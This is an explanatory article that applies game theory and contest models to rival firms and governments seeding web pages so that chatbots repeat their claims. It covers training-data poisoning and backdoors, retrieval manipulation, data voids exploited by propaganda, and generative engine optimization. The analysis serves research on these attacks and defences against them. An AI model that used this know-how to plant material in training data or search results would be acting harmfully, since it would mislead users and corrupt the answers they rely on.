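# Competition among influence actors targeting the same language model

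## How outside parties shape what a language model says

A language model is a program that has learned to produce text from a very large body of text, and a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Gemini is a language model that people can ask questions. Outside parties have a stake in some of the answers. When a user asks which camera to buy, every camera maker wants the chatbot to name its product. When a user asks who is to blame for the war in Ukraine, or which country Crimea belongs to, the Russian and Ukrainian governments want opposite answers. None of these parties controls the chatbot, but they can publish material that reaches it, and planted pages have already changed the answers of commercial chatbots.

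An *influence actor* is any party that publishes or places material to change a language model's answers. *Seeding* is putting material online, or into a data source, so that a model will train on it or retrieve it. Much of the research on seeding tests one actor at a time, but a question worth money or political advantage usually attracts several. Their efforts might cancel out, grow into a costly race, or let the actor with the most to spend determine the answer.

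### Two routes from a page to an answer

Suppose a camera maker publishes a page that praises its new camera. One way the page can affect a chatbot's answers is through training. Developers build training sets largely from crawls, which are automated copies of the public web, and filter them before training a model. The page has no effect this way until a developer trains a model on data that includes it, and even then it is a tiny part of that data. The effect is also hard to trace and undo. If the camera maker deletes the page, the model's weights, which are the numbers that store what it has learned, do not change.

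A handful of pages may be enough to influence a model even when its training data is very large. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that nearly the same number of planted documents worked on models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (a measure of a model's size), although the larger models trained on 20 times more clean data. Those attacks included backdoors, which are planted associations that make a model misbehave when a particular trigger appears. Planted documents have no competition over a rare trigger, but changing the answer to an ordinary question is probably harder because thousands of other pages also discuss it.

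Text from rival influence actors can end up in the same training data. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched an open training set for state media, meaning outlets that a government owns, runs or heavily influences. They compared 215,984 English-language articles from the Russian side with 4,066 from the Ukrainian side. Russian outlets wrote that Crimea "rejoined" Russia, while Ukrainian outlets wrote that Russia "annexed" it. State media from all countries make up well under 1% of the English crawls, so this imbalance is a poor guide to everything a model learns about Crimea. An actor's share of the state media text can also grow without the actor publishing more. Among state media pages in those crawls, the share from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025, and Li and colleagues attribute the last jump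 to independent publishers blocking crawlers.

The other, much quicker route is *retrieval*, in which a chatbot fetches outside documents and gives them to the model before it answers. OpenAI tells site owners that its search results take about 24 hours to reflect a change in their crawler settings, and lets them admit its search crawler while refusing the one that gathers training data. Retrieval is also reversible, since a page that drops out of the search results no longer reaches the model. The cited pages change over time even if nobody deletes anything. *What Drives AI Citations?* (Chen and Koudas, 2026) collected daily answers to 651 questions about home internet for 90 days. Periods two weeks apart shared 40% of the variation in how often ChatGPT cited different pages of the same website, while periods ten weeks apart shared only 14%.

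Reversibility applies to pages more than to claims, though. Sadeghi (2025), in *AI and Data Voids*, describes the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish Russian propaganda. Some chatbots stopped citing those sites and went on repeating the same falsehoods from other sources. (Sadeghi works for NewsGuard, which sells a product meant to stop this.)

A model's training also affects what it retrieves. Chen and Koudas asked ChatGPT's model, with search switched off, which brands it would recommend. With search on, the model included a brand from that list in its search queries in 67% of cases, compared with 11% for other brands. When the model mentioned a brand that the question had not named, no cited page named it either in 46% of cases. A camera maker with a long record in the training data therefore has an advantage in retrieval too. Whether an actor could create such an advantage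 on purpose is an open question. Chen and Koudas hypothesize that it is possible, but they did not try to change what a model had learned.

### The steps of retrieval

Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a survey of 45 studies, writes the chance that a chatbot cites a given page as a product:

P(cited) = P(search runs) × P(page fetched, if search runs) × P(page cited, if fetched)

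If a chatbot searches the web for half of its answers, the search retrieves a particular page one time in five, and the chatbot cites the retrieved page two times in five, the page is cited in 4% of answers. If rewriting the page doubled how often the chatbot cites it after retrieving it, the page would be cited in 8% of answers.

A newly planted page can reach a chatbot's answer only if the chatbot runs a search. This applies equally to every rival, so they do not compete for places at this stage. Martinez reports a measurement by Schulte and colleagues in which 57.8% of ChatGPT runs involved no search, while Zhang, He and Yao (2026), in *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption*, found a search on 98.64% of their ChatGPT prompts. The questions and set-ups differed, and neither figure is a general rate.

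When a chatbot runs a search, it rarely looks up the user's own words. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT search* help page, the system rewrites a question into targeted queries and may send more specific ones after seeing the first results. Google calls its version "query fan-out", in which a question about a weedy lawn becomes several queries about herbicides and prevention. When Chen and Koudas replayed their questions through a small OpenAI model, they counted about four queries per question, and the queries from two runs on the same day overlapped by just 2.7%. Influence actors therefore can't see the queries they are targeting, and the queries change every time, which presumably favours whoever has the resources to cover many phrasings.

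The queries return a pool of documents. In the replay, the pool averaged 26 pages, of which ChatGPT cited 3, and it cited only pages that its own search had returned. It cited higher-ranked pages far more often: 43.8% of those it ranked first, 12.2% of those at ranks six to ten, and 3.5% of those at ranks eleven to twenty. Position itself explains part of this difference. When Chen and Koudas showed the model the same eight sources in different orders, it cited a source in 60% of answers if the source came first and 43% if it came last. Position had no such effect on Gemini's model.

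Next the system fills the context, the text that the model reads before it answers. *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the selection mainly as a hard cutoff, in which only the top *k* documents go in. If *k* is ten, the page in eleventh place contributes nothing, and it can enter only by pushing another page out. Rivals compete for a fixed number of places most plainly at this step. They also compete for a fixed number of places in the answer if the user has asked for, say, the three best cameras.

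Citations are scarce too. Zhang and colleagues counted an average of 6.88 per prompt for ChatGPT, 12.06 for Google and 16.35 for Perplexity, an AI search engine. A page can also be cited without shaping the answer much. The study's score for how far a cited page influenced the text, which combines repeated mentions, position and shared wording, averaged 0.27 for ChatGPT and about 0.06 for the other two. A link may be enough for a camera maker, but a government that wants Crimea described in its own terms needs its wording in the answer.

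All this assumes that there are enough pages to fill the places. A *data void* is a question on which little reliable material exists, so a few planted pages can dominate. Sadeghi, who takes the term from Microsoft researchers, gives the example of Jepp Hansen, supposedly a Danish F-16 pilot, whom Russian state media reported killed in Ukraine in January 2025. The Danish military denied having any such instructor, and almost nothing else online was connected to the name. Several chatbots repeated the story. Ukraine had no competing page because it had no reason to write about an invented person before the story appeared.

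Thin coverage gives single pages more weight in commerce as well. In a niche market for business software, Chen and Koudas found that the odds of ChatGPT naming a vendor were 39.7 times as high when a cited third-party page named that vendor. Among large internet providers, the odds were 4.2 times as high. A whole language can also have very little coverage, and state media supply 17.8% of the Uyghur web pages that Li and colleagues examined.

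### Who competes with whom

Russia and Ukraine want incompatible answers about Crimea, so a model that reports both claims still cannot endorse both. Camera makers competing for places on a list of recommendations are milder rivals, since a list of five has room for several of them and third place still has some value. Other actors support the same answer. A camera maker, its dealers and an enthusiastic reviewer all add pages in favour of one camera, just as the Pravda network repeats what Russian state media have already published. These allies make it more likely that at least one page survives each step, but their pages may also crowd each other out of the context, and each ally may prefer to leave the expense to the others. Two firms can also be both rivals and allies, as when camera makers compete for places on the list but share an interest in keeping the model from answering that a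 phone is good enough.

The *platform*, the company that runs the chatbot or search engine, sets the rules for the other players. Wen and colleagues use the example of a user who asks ChatGPT for the best office chair. The user wants neutral advice, the platform wants to give a helpful answer, and a retailer wants sales. The retailer hires a firm that does *generative engine optimization* (GEO), changing content so that chatbots and AI search cite or repeat it more. The platform decides which pages are eligible, how to rank them, how many go into the context and how to treat those that cheat. Google's spam policies count attempts to manipulate its AI responses as spam. PPC Land (2026) dates this clarification to 15 May 2026 and describes it as an application of existing rules. According to Google's guide for site owners, making separate pages for every variation of a query also breaks those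 policies if it is done mainly to manipulate rankings or AI answers.

Developers have similar power over training. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes how the developers of one model excluded blacklisted sources of disinformation and filtered Russian-language pages by topic, reasoning that Russian law suppresses all but the state's view on some subjects. Such rules rarely affect all rivals equally. Martinez points out that an overly strict filter against promotion can penalize small publishers that describe their products honestly, while a lax one favours actors that can produce pages in bulk.

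### Three possible outcomes

*Cancellation* means that the answer ends up near where it would have been with no seeding. The baseline should be an unseeded version of the same system rather than an even split between the rivals, because models have leanings of their own. *Competing Influence in LLM Populations* (2026) simulates two campaigns with equal budgets, one for a claim and one against it, targeting a population of language models. It treats the result as depending partly on the models' built-in tendencies.

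Li and colleagues showed the same thing with retrieval. They asked four models, all now old, 720 questions about disputed territories. Answers agreed more across languages when the models read state media from all the claimants together than when they read only state media from the country whose language the question was in. But the combined sources also caused the largest drops from the models' original agreement with Wikipedia, which the researchers used as the reference for accuracy.

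In Chen and Koudas's replay, the pages that ChatGPT cited on two runs of the same question on the same day overlapped by 15%. With that much noise, a single before-and-after comparison proves very little.

*Escalation* means that rivals spend or manipulate more while their relative positions hardly change. Showing it requires tracking both effort and position over time, because rising budgets alone might only reflect a growing market.

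*Resource advantage* means that a model's answers favor the actors with the largest budgets, an effect that is easy to confuse with fame. When Chen and Koudas gave models product profiles and then revealed the brand names, the rankings shifted two to three times as much as they did between identical prompts, though the facts about each product had not changed. A big brand may top a list because it spent more to influence the model, or because it was familiar from training. Varying the budgets while keeping the brands the same would help separate these explanations.

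These outcomes can occur together. Two large camera makers might cancel out each other's efforts, spend more each year doing so, and push a small maker off the list. Martinez recommends experiments at several adoption rates (the share of competing documents whose owners use a given optimization method), because a method that helps one early user may stop helping once everyone has copied it.

### A game between two sellers

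Game theory can help explain how rivals get into such a position. A *payoff* is what a player ends up with once everyone has chosen. Suppose a chatbot's recommendations bring two camera makers, Alpha and Beta, a combined profit of $100,000 before any spending on seeding. If neither company seeds, or both do, they split the profit evenly. If only one seeds, it gets $80,000 and the other gets $20,000. Seeding costs a company $20,000.

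| | Beta does not seed | Beta seeds |
|---|---|---|
| **Alpha does not seed** | Alpha 50, Beta 50 | Alpha 20, Beta 60 |
| **Alpha seeds** | Alpha 60, Beta 20 | Alpha 30, Beta 30 |

Seeding raises Alpha's payoff from 50 to 60 if Beta does not seed, and from 20 to 30 if Beta does. Beta faces the same payoffs, so both seed and get 30 each, when they would have got 50 each if neither had seeded. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each player does better by attacking, whatever the others do, but all end up worse off than if none had attacked. Mutual seeding is also a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only its own. If Alpha alone stopped seeding, its payoff would fall from 30 to 20.

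In a *zero-sum game*, whatever one player gains the others lose. Dividing the 100 is zero-sum, but the game as a whole is not, because seeding costs money. The payoffs add up to 100 when nobody seeds and to 60 when both makers do. When both seed, the chatbot recommends the same cameras as if neither had, and the makers are 40 poorer in total, which is both cancellation and escalation. If Beta cannot raise the 20 needed to seed, Alpha seeds alone and takes most of the sales, which is resource advantage.

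The makers face a dilemma only if seeding is cheap enough. Seeding brings in 30 of extra sales whatever the rival does, so both makers seed if it costs 20 and neither does if it costs 40. A platform that misses many planted pages could still end the race if the expected penalty pushed the cost of seeding above 30. Repeated play may also change the choice. Hu (2025), whose model Martinez describes, treats attacks as an infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma and studies when rivals would cooperate. The payoffs would be different for Russia and Ukraine, since neither government measures its return in sales, and it is hard to see what either would gain if both stayed silent about Crimea.

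## Contest theory: what rivals spend and who wins

In the game above, Alpha and Beta could only choose whether to seed. A real camera maker also decides how much to spend, and the best amount depends on what its rivals spend. Economists call this a *contest*: rivals pay for their efforts up front, with no refunds, and those efforts determine who wins. Economists use contests to study advertising, litigation and armed conflict, among other things (Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2012).

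### The Tullock contest

A *contest success function* is a formula that turns every rival's effort into each one's chance of winning. The economist Gordon Tullock proposed the best-known version in 1980:

p_i = x_i^r / (x_1^r + x_2^r + … + x_n^r)

Here x_i is what actor i spends, n is the number of rivals, and the exponent r is the contest's *decisiveness*, meaning how strongly a small lead in effort raises the chance of winning. If r is 0, spending makes no difference. Against a single rival, an actor that pays for 60% of the seeding wins 60% of the time if r is 1 and 69% of the time if r is 2. Corchón (2007), in *The theory of contests*, notes that p_i can also be a share of the prize, which suits a chatbot that recommends Alpha in some answers and Beta in others.

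Suppose every rival values the prize at V. Actor i's expected profit is then V × p_i − x_i, and it keeps spending until one more dollar brings back exactly one dollar. When all rivals spend the same amount x, an extra dollar raises an actor's chance of winning by r(n−1)/(n²x). Multiplying this by V and setting the result equal to 1 gives the equilibrium:

x = rV(n−1)/n²

If the prize is worth 100 (in thousands of dollars, as before) and r is 1, two rivals spend 25 each, or 50 in all, while ten rivals spend 9 each, or 90 in all. *Rent dissipation*, the share of a prize's value that rivals spend competing for it, therefore rises from 50% to 90%. Every rival has the same chance of winning as if nobody had spent anything, so the spending gives no one an advantage. It lowers each rival's expected profit from 50 to 25 when there are two rivals, and from 10 to 1 when there are ten.

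The formula holds only if r is at most n/(n−1), which is 2 for two rivals and about 1.11 for ten. Above that limit, everyone following the formula would spend at a loss and do better to quit. But if all the others quit, a tiny amount of spending would win the whole prize, so quitting isn't stable either. The rivals instead choose their spending at random, and *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) gives their expected profit as zero. With r at 1.2, two rivals would spend 60 between them, while ten would spend the entire 100 on average.

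Contests made up of several battles are a little less wasteful. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) proves that rivals never spend the full value of the prize if the contest can end after a finite number of battles. A rival that falls behind gets discouraged and cuts back. However, the upper limit on spending gets closer to the full value of the prize as the minimum number of battles needed to end the contest increases.

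Corchón's version of the formula includes a cost per unit of effort, which has no effect on total spending. If language models make a page ten times cheaper to write, the rivals plant ten times as many pages, spend the same money and have the same chances of winning. A high enough price ended the competition in the simpler game, but here rivals can respond by planting fewer pages.

### Unequal rivals

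Now suppose the chatbot's recommendation is worth 100 to Alpha and only 25 to Beta. With r at 1, Alpha spends 16, Beta spends 4, and Alpha wins 80% of the time. Their total of 20 is far less than the 50 that two rivals with stakes of 100 would spend, because Beta has little reason to spend heavily, so Alpha has little need to.

Alpha's expected profit is 64, compared with 50 if neither maker had seeded and they had split the recommendations evenly. Beta's profit falls from 12.5 to 1, so Beta would welcome a ban on seeding and Alpha would not. Corchón shows that the stronger of two rivals gains from the contest, as Alpha does here, whenever its stake is more than about 2.4 times the other's.

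*Rent-Seeking with Asymmetric Valuations* (Nti, 1999) found that when the favorite's stake grows, the favorite spends more and the underdog spends less, but when the underdog's stake grows, both spend more. If Beta's stake doubled to 50, its spending would rise from 4 to about 11 and Alpha's from 16 to about 22.

"Stronger" in these examples means having more at stake, not having more money. The contest has no budget limits, and a rich government that cares little about a question spends little on it. Lower costs have the same effect on the odds of winning as higher stakes. If both makers valued the recommendation at 100 but Alpha could produce a page for a quarter of what Beta pays, Alpha would again win 80% of the time, but each would spend 16, so they would look evenly matched to anyone comparing only their spending.

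Fame can produce the same figures. Suppose both makers have the same stakes and costs, but the language model favors Alpha because its training data mentioned Alpha more, so that equal seeding gives Alpha 80% of recommendations. In Corchón's two-player formula, each maker again spends 16 and Alpha's share stays at 80%. With three or more rivals, the final shares can differ from the shares under equal seeding. For example, the least familiar of three brands falls from 25% to 14%, while the other two rise from 37.5% to 43% each, even though all three have the same amount at stake.

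A third rival can also drive out a weak one. In a two-player Tullock contest with r = 1, both sides always spend something. With three players, according to *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation* (2026), a player stays out if its cost per unit of effort, divided by its stake, exceeds the sum of the other two players' ratios. If two large makers each have a stake of 100 and all costs are equal, a small maker stays out unless its stake is above 50. Beta, with its stake of 25, won a fifth of the time against Alpha alone. If a second maker with Alpha's stake enters, Beta spends nothing, and the two large makers spend 25 each and split the prize.

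When allies such as Alpha's dealers and fans all benefit from the same recommendation, each would like the others to do the seeding. Corchón finds that if each additional unit of effort costs an ally more than the last, a larger group still makes more effort in total than a smaller one, though each member makes less. The larger group can make less effort in total when the allies have to divide the prize, as dealers do when they compete for the same buyers.

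### When the highest effort always wins

The stronger side's advantage also depends on the contest's decisiveness, r. *Optimal Accuracy of Unbiased Tullock Contests with Two Heterogeneous Players* (Sahm, 2022) shows that the stronger side's chance of winning rises with r until r reaches 2, then stays flat. Total spending rises at first and then falls as r increases. The figures for Alpha and Beta, with stakes of 100 and 25, are below.

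| Decisiveness r | Alpha spends | Beta spends | Total | Alpha wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11.1 | 2.8 | 13.9 | 67% |
| 1 | 16 | 4 | 20 | 80% |
| 2 or more | 12.5 | 3.1 | 15.6 | 87.5% |

The last row gives averages because the rivals there behave as they would in an *all-pay auction*, in which the highest effort always wins and everyone pays. Neither maker can settle on a fixed amount. If Beta always spent 10, Alpha would spend slightly more and Beta would have wasted its money. Winning is worth only 25 to Beta, so it never spends more than that, and Alpha never needs to either. In the equilibrium from *Colonel Blotto Games with Favoritism* (2021), Alpha picks an amount between 0 and 25 at random. Beta spends nothing three times out of four and otherwise picks at random from the same range. Beta wins half the times it spends anything, or one time in eight overall, and makes no profit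 on average.

If both makers had stakes of 100, each would spend 50 on average, so their combined spending would on average equal the whole prize. Unequal stakes therefore seem to reduce spending, but this conclusion depends heavily on the makers knowing each other's stakes.

### Independent material

The Tullock formula has an odd feature: if nobody spends anything, a single dollar wins the whole prize. Rivals can therefore never settle on leaving a question alone. This is unrealistic for a chatbot, which usually has reviews, encyclopedia entries and news reports to draw on as well. Blavatskyy (2010), in *Contest success function with the possibility of a draw*, worked out the mathematical basis for contests that may have no winner. A simple version, with r at 1, adds a fixed mass h to the denominator:

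p_i = x_i / (h + x_1 + x_2 + … + x_n)

Here h is the amount of independent material on the question, measured in the same units as the seeding. The numbers below are illustrative, not measurements from a chatbot.

If two opposed campaigns of 50 each are added to independent pages that lean neither way on average, the average lean of all the material doesn't change. But the independent share falls from 100% to 50% if h is 100, and to about 9% if h is 10. A researcher who measured only the average lean would conclude that the campaigns had done nothing, although about 91% of what the chatbot reads on the second question is now propaganda.

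Independent pages often lean one way, usually because the evidence does. If 80% of them support a claim, two equal campaigns for and against it reduce support to 65% when h is 100 and to 53% when h is 10. Equal campaigns thus help whichever side has less independent support, so a government with a weak case might start a campaign even if it expects its opponent to run an equal one.

The formula also shows which questions are worth seeding. Suppose each of two rivals values the prize at $100. If h is 100, the first dollar of seeding returns only about a dollar, so neither rival spends anything. If h is 10, each spends about $24, and the independent share drops to 17%. Data voids, where h is low, attract seeding for this reason and because they are easier to dominate.

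Costs affect the outcome again once h is in the formula. If the price of a page halves, the question with 100 units of independent material becomes worth contesting. Each rival plants about 31 units, and the independent share falls to 62%. Cheap machine-written text could expose questions that used to be safe, while a platform protects them by making seeding more expensive.

The term h includes only material on the question at stake, so it may be close to zero for a backdoor with a rare trigger, no matter how large the training set is.

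A contest can also end in a draw if the chatbot replies that the sources disagree, as it might whenever two campaigns are about equally strong. In *Contests with draws*, Vesperoni and Yildizparlak study contests in which a draw is most likely when efforts are equal. They find that rivals can spend more than in a Tullock contest, even if a draw is worth nothing to them. A platform that has its chatbot report both sides of every dispute might therefore encourage rivals to spend more.

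### Dividing a budget among many questions

Most influence actors care about more than one question. In a *Colonel Blotto game*, two sides each divide a fixed budget among several battlefields, and whoever commits more to a battlefield wins it. Unspent budget has no value.

Suppose Alpha can plant 100 pages and Beta 25, and ten questions about cameras matter equally to both. If each spreads its pages evenly, Alpha has 10 on every question, Beta has 2.5, and Beta wins nothing. If Beta instead puts 12.5 on each of two questions, it wins both. Alpha would defend those two if it could guess them, so both makers have to be unpredictable. In equilibrium, each question looks like the all-pay auction above. Beta plants no pages on about three-quarters of the questions and wins half of the rest, or one question in eight overall.

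Beta can do better on questions that Alpha neglects. *Colonel Blotto Games with Favoritism* analyzes versions of the game in which one side already has resources on some battlefields or gets more out of each unit. If Alpha already has 15 pages about the best camera for weddings and none about the best camera for caving, Beta needs 16 pages to win the first question and one page to win the second. Beta keeps the caving question only if Alpha doesn't know or doesn't care about cavers, since Alpha could take it back with a few more pages. An actor can also create a new battlefield, as Russian state media did when they made up the Danish pilot.

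A weak actor sometimes does better to spread its effort than to concentrate it. *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players* (Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies two unequal players who fight n Tullock contests at once. When r is at most 2/(n+1), or 0.2 for nine questions, both players spread their effort evenly over all the contests. This is presumably because returns diminish quickly at such a low r, so the first few pages on a question do far more than the next few. The players pay for each unit of effort and have no fixed budget, so the result doesn't contradict the Blotto game, but it suggests that a small actor should concentrate only where a lead in pages clearly decides the answer.

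### Unknown rivals and uncertain effects

Unlike Alpha, real influence actors rarely know exactly who their rivals are or what those rivals stand to gain. They can't see who else is seeding content on a question, let alone how much a rival would pay to win it.

Kirkegaard (2010), in *Incomplete Information and Rent Dissipation in Deterministic Contests*, studied all-pay auctions between two contestants. If they know each other's stakes and start out equal, total spending falls when one becomes stronger. If each knows only its own stake and the range from which the other's is drawn, a small increase in one side's strength makes both spend more. Even slight uncertainty is enough to cause this reversal. When one side is vastly stronger, the weak side spends almost nothing in both cases. So inequality may not reduce spending between two fairly similar camera makers, though it should still discourage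 a tiny firm from competing with a giant.

Contest theory also assumes that each rival maximizes its own profit. Firms new to GEO may instead copy whichever competitor seems to be winning. *Evolutionary equilibrium in contests* (2018) examines strategies that survive by outperforming their rivals' strategies in contests where participation is uncertain. Players spend more than in a Nash equilibrium because hurting a rival now counts as success. If entry is voluntary and costs something, their combined spending can exceed the value of the prize at any level of decisiveness.

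The effect of spending, r, is just as uncertain, and a single value is unlikely to describe a whole chatbot. The cutoff for entering the context resembles an all-pay auction with *k* prizes. Choosing which of the admitted pages to cite looks more like a lottery, given how much the citations changed between identical runs in Chen and Koudas's replay. An actor could face a high r at one step and a low r at the next, and in theory the best amount to spend is different for each.

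Tullock's formula also implies that a new rival takes recommendations from the existing ones in proportion to what they had. Corchón calls this assumption debatable, and gives the example of a sports league in which removing one team changes the odds between the other two. The assumption also looks doubtful for chatbots. If a newcomer sells a near copy of Alpha's camera, and Beta's camera is quite different, the newcomer will probably take a larger share of Alpha's recommendations than of Beta's.

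### Readers who expect bias

In a Tullock contest, effort leads directly to success, and the model has no readers who wonder who wrote the pages. *Strategic Manipulation of Internet Opinion Forums* (Dellarocas, 2006) adds such readers to the theory. In its model, firms can pay to post anonymous messages that praise their own products, and consumers know that some of the praise is fake.

Suppose buyers expect every camera maker to use fake reviews to inflate its average rating by one star, so they subtract a star from each. If all the makers do this, buyers end up with the right ratings. But if one maker stays honest, its four-star camera looks like a three-star one. Dellarocas calls this a "rat race". When honest opinions are precise enough, every firm and society would be better off if manipulation were impossible, yet each firm has to keep paying for it because buyers will mark its rating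 down anyway.

Manipulation makes a forum more informative when better firms do more of it, because their fake praise exaggerates real differences in quality. It hides those differences when worse firms do more. Dellarocas finds that the outcome depends on whether the maker of a good product or a bad one gains more from extra praise, after subtracting its cost. A maker with repeat customers might gain most from praising a good camera, while one that sells to each customer once might gain most from praising a bad one. In Mayzlin's (2006) *Promotional Chat on the Internet*, firms spend more on promoting inferior products, but online word of mouth remains persuasive because enough of it is still honest.

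All this assumes that readers discount inflated claims by the right amount, and nothing in particular ensures that a language model will. It often can't tell who paid for a page, and training may have taught it to judge pages by how relevant or confident they sound. If it takes every page at face value, a maker that stays honest still loses to rivals that inflate, so each maker has to inflate to keep up. But users are now worse off too. When all the makers inflate equally, the chatbot may still rank the cameras correctly, but it will wrongly tell a user who asks about a single three-star camera that it deserves four.

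A model can also discount too much. If it gives no weight to anything a manufacturer publishes, it ignores accurate specifications and gives manufacturers a reason to disguise their pages as independent reviews. Users may also discount answers themselves, but they would need to know how much seeding influenced an answer, and a chatbot's fluent summary hides most of the signs that make people suspect a fake review.

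Dellarocas suggests filters that make manipulation more expensive, and argues that as honest contributions grow, firms gain more from these filters than consumers do. This applies only partly to chatbots, because when a model fails to discount manipulated content, its users have at least as much to gain from filters as the firms do.

### Rivals who reveal information

Seeding may also put true and useful pages online. In work published in 2017, the economists Matthew Gentzkow and Emir Kamenica asked when competition among persuaders gives the reader more information. In their model, each persuader chooses what kind of test to run and must report the result honestly. The reader knows how each test works and draws the correct conclusion from the result.

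Suppose 30% of new cameras have a good battery, and a buyer will buy Alpha's camera only if its battery is at least 50% likely to be good. Without a test, the buyer never buys. Alpha can commission a lenient test that passes every good battery and three-sevenths of the bad ones. The test passes 60% of cameras, and half of those have good batteries, which is just enough to persuade the buyer, so Alpha makes a sale 60% of the time. Beta, which loses a sale whenever Alpha makes one, responds with a strict test that passes only good batteries. The buyer now knows whether the battery is good, and Alpha's sales fall to 30%.

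Alpha can't counter this, because publishing more tests won't make the buyer forget the strict one. Gentzkow and Kamenica assume that each persuader can add information on its own and that none can reduce what the others have revealed. Under these assumptions, no equilibrium leaves out information that some persuader would gain by revealing. If two persuaders want opposite things, as Russia and Ukraine do, keeping information hidden usually helps one side, so the other has a reason to reveal it.

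Laboratory evidence supports the basic idea. In the experiment in Wu and Ye's *Competition in Persuasion* (2021), two rivals who revealed information in turn together revealed more than a single persuader did. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) shows theoretically that sellers competing for one customer each disclose more as their number increases, and approach full disclosure as it becomes very large. More camera makers would therefore leave buyers better informed, whereas adding rivals to the Tullock contest only increased waste.

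This theory fits chatbots badly. Seeders can publish falsehoods, and a model can't interpret a test correctly without information about who chose it and which other results the maker withheld. Even if every page is true, the model's context can hold only a limited number of documents. If it holds ten, and ten highly ranked pages about Alpha's lens fill it, Beta's battery test never reaches the model. Alpha has then reduced what its rival revealed, which Gentzkow and Kamenica's persuaders cannot do.

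## Game models of publishers and the platform that ranks them

Unlike a Tullock contest, several models include a platform that ranks pages and publishers who rewrite their pages in response to the rankings. The earliest of these models predate chatbots.

### Writing for a ranking

Most search engines rank pages by how likely they are to be relevant to the query. If pages never changed, this method would serve users best. Ben Basat, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2017), in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Adversarial Retrieval Setting*, studied what happens when publishers choose their topics with the ranking in mind. In their model, a publisher earns something whenever its page ranks first, and equally good pages on the same topic take turns in first place.

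Suppose two-thirds of camera searches are about travel and one-third are about caving. If Alpha and Beta both write about travel, each comes first in a third of all searches. Neither would gain by switching to caving, which would also bring in a third. Both writing about travel is therefore a Nash equilibrium, even though the cavers find nothing. Ben Basat and colleagues prove that relevance ranking never does worse than this when two equally skilled publishers each write about one topic, so the best possible arrangement serves users at most 1.5 times as well as the worst equilibrium. No other ranking rule guarantees a better ratio.

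Relevance ranking is no longer always the best rule if some publishers write better than others, and adding randomness can then help users. Suppose that out of 100 searches, 60 are about travel and 40 are about caving. Alpha can write a perfect page on either topic. Beta can write only about travel, and its page is 90% as useful as Alpha's. Strict relevance ranking always puts Alpha's travel page first, so Alpha writes about travel and gets 60 searches, while people searching for caving find nothing. If the search engine chose between the two travel pages with equal probability, Alpha would get 30 searches by writing about travel or 40 by writing about caving, so it would switch to caving. Beta's page would then serve the travel searches, and the total benefit to users would rise from 60 to 94.

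*Studying Ranking-Incentivized Web Dynamics* (2020) describes the drawback of strict relevance ranking as a loss of topical diversity, which is a problem even when every publisher is honest. Ben Basat and colleagues assume that a publisher gains exactly as much from a visit as the visitor does. That assumption fails for a spammer, or for a government promoting a false claim.

### When manipulation improves a ranking

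Berman and Katona (2013), in *The Role of Search Engine Optimization in Search Marketing*, drop this assumption. Each of their two websites has a quality, which is what a visitor gets from it, and a separate value per visitor, which is what the site earns. The search engine can't measure quality exactly, so it gives each site a score:

score = quality + α × SEO effort + random error

Here α is how strongly effort affects the score. The model covers only SEO that raises a page's rank without improving the page. The site with the higher score gets the only unpaid link. In an earlier version of the work, Berman and Katona describe this as an all-pay auction with noise and head starts, in which a site's head start is its quality.

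SEO can help users if the better site also earns more per visitor, because that site then spends more on SEO and corrects some of the search engine's errors. If the worse site earns more, SEO adds to the errors. Suppose the better site leads by 1 point in quality, the error adds or subtracts up to 2 points for each site, α is 1, and one site earns 2 per visitor while the other earns 1. Without SEO, the better site comes first 72% of the time. With SEO, it comes first 75% of the time if it is the higher earner and 68% if it is the lower earner. Both sites pay for these small changes. Berman and Katona find that when α is small, the better site makes a profit on SEO only if it earns more than twice as much per visitor as its rival.

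If both sites can also afford ads, SEO instead favors the better site, regardless of which site earns more. Visitors who land on the bad site keep looking and click on the good site's ad, so the bad site gains nothing from the top link and stops paying for SEO. The good site keeps paying because the unpaid link saves it the cost of the ad. SEO therefore reduces the search engine's revenue in exactly the cases where it helps users, so the company still has a reason to discourage it.

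This only works if visitors can easily check a second site and can recognize quality. Someone who asks a chatbot for a camera and buys the first one it names does neither. The version without ads is probably the better guide to planted recommendations. In that version, as with fake reviews, the outcome depends on whether good or bad products earn more per sale.

### A repeated prisoner's dilemma

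Both of those models describe a single round, so publishers can't punish each other for manipulating. *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* (Hu, 2025) models a repeated game, in which they can. In each period, two sellers decide whether to attack by publishing content that manipulates the chatbot's ranking. An attack costs c and succeeds with probability a. If only one attack succeeds, that seller takes the whole market. If both succeed, users get worse answers and lose trust, so the sellers split a market shrunk to a fraction β of its value. If none succeeds, they split the full market.

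The table gives each seller's average payoff as a share of the market. The example assumes a market worth $100,000 a month, attacks that cost $10,000 and work half the time, and a β of 0.4.

| | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **R**: neither attacks | 1/2 | $50,000 |
| **T**: only this seller attacks | 1/2 + a/2 − c | $65,000 |
| **S**: only the rival attacks | (1 − a)/2 | $25,000 |
| **P**: both attack | 1/2 − (1 − β)a²/2 − c | $32,500 |

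In a single month this is a prisoner's dilemma, and both sellers attack. Over many months, each can threaten to attack forever if the other attacks once. Whether the threat works depends on the discount factor δ, which is how much a dollar next month is worth to a seller today. Holding back forever is worth R + δR + δ²R + …, or R/(1 − δ). Attacking now brings in T this month and P in every later month, for a total of T + δP/(1 − δ). Holding back is at least as good if

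R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ)

Multiplying by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

In the example, the threshold is 15/32.5, or 0.46, so the sellers can avoid attacking each other if a dollar next month is worth at least 46 cents to them today. If attacks cost $1,000 instead of $10,000, the threshold rises to 0.74. If the $10,000 is a one-time expense that makes all later attacks free, it is 0.67. If the rival threatens only to retaliate once and then stop, it is 0.60.

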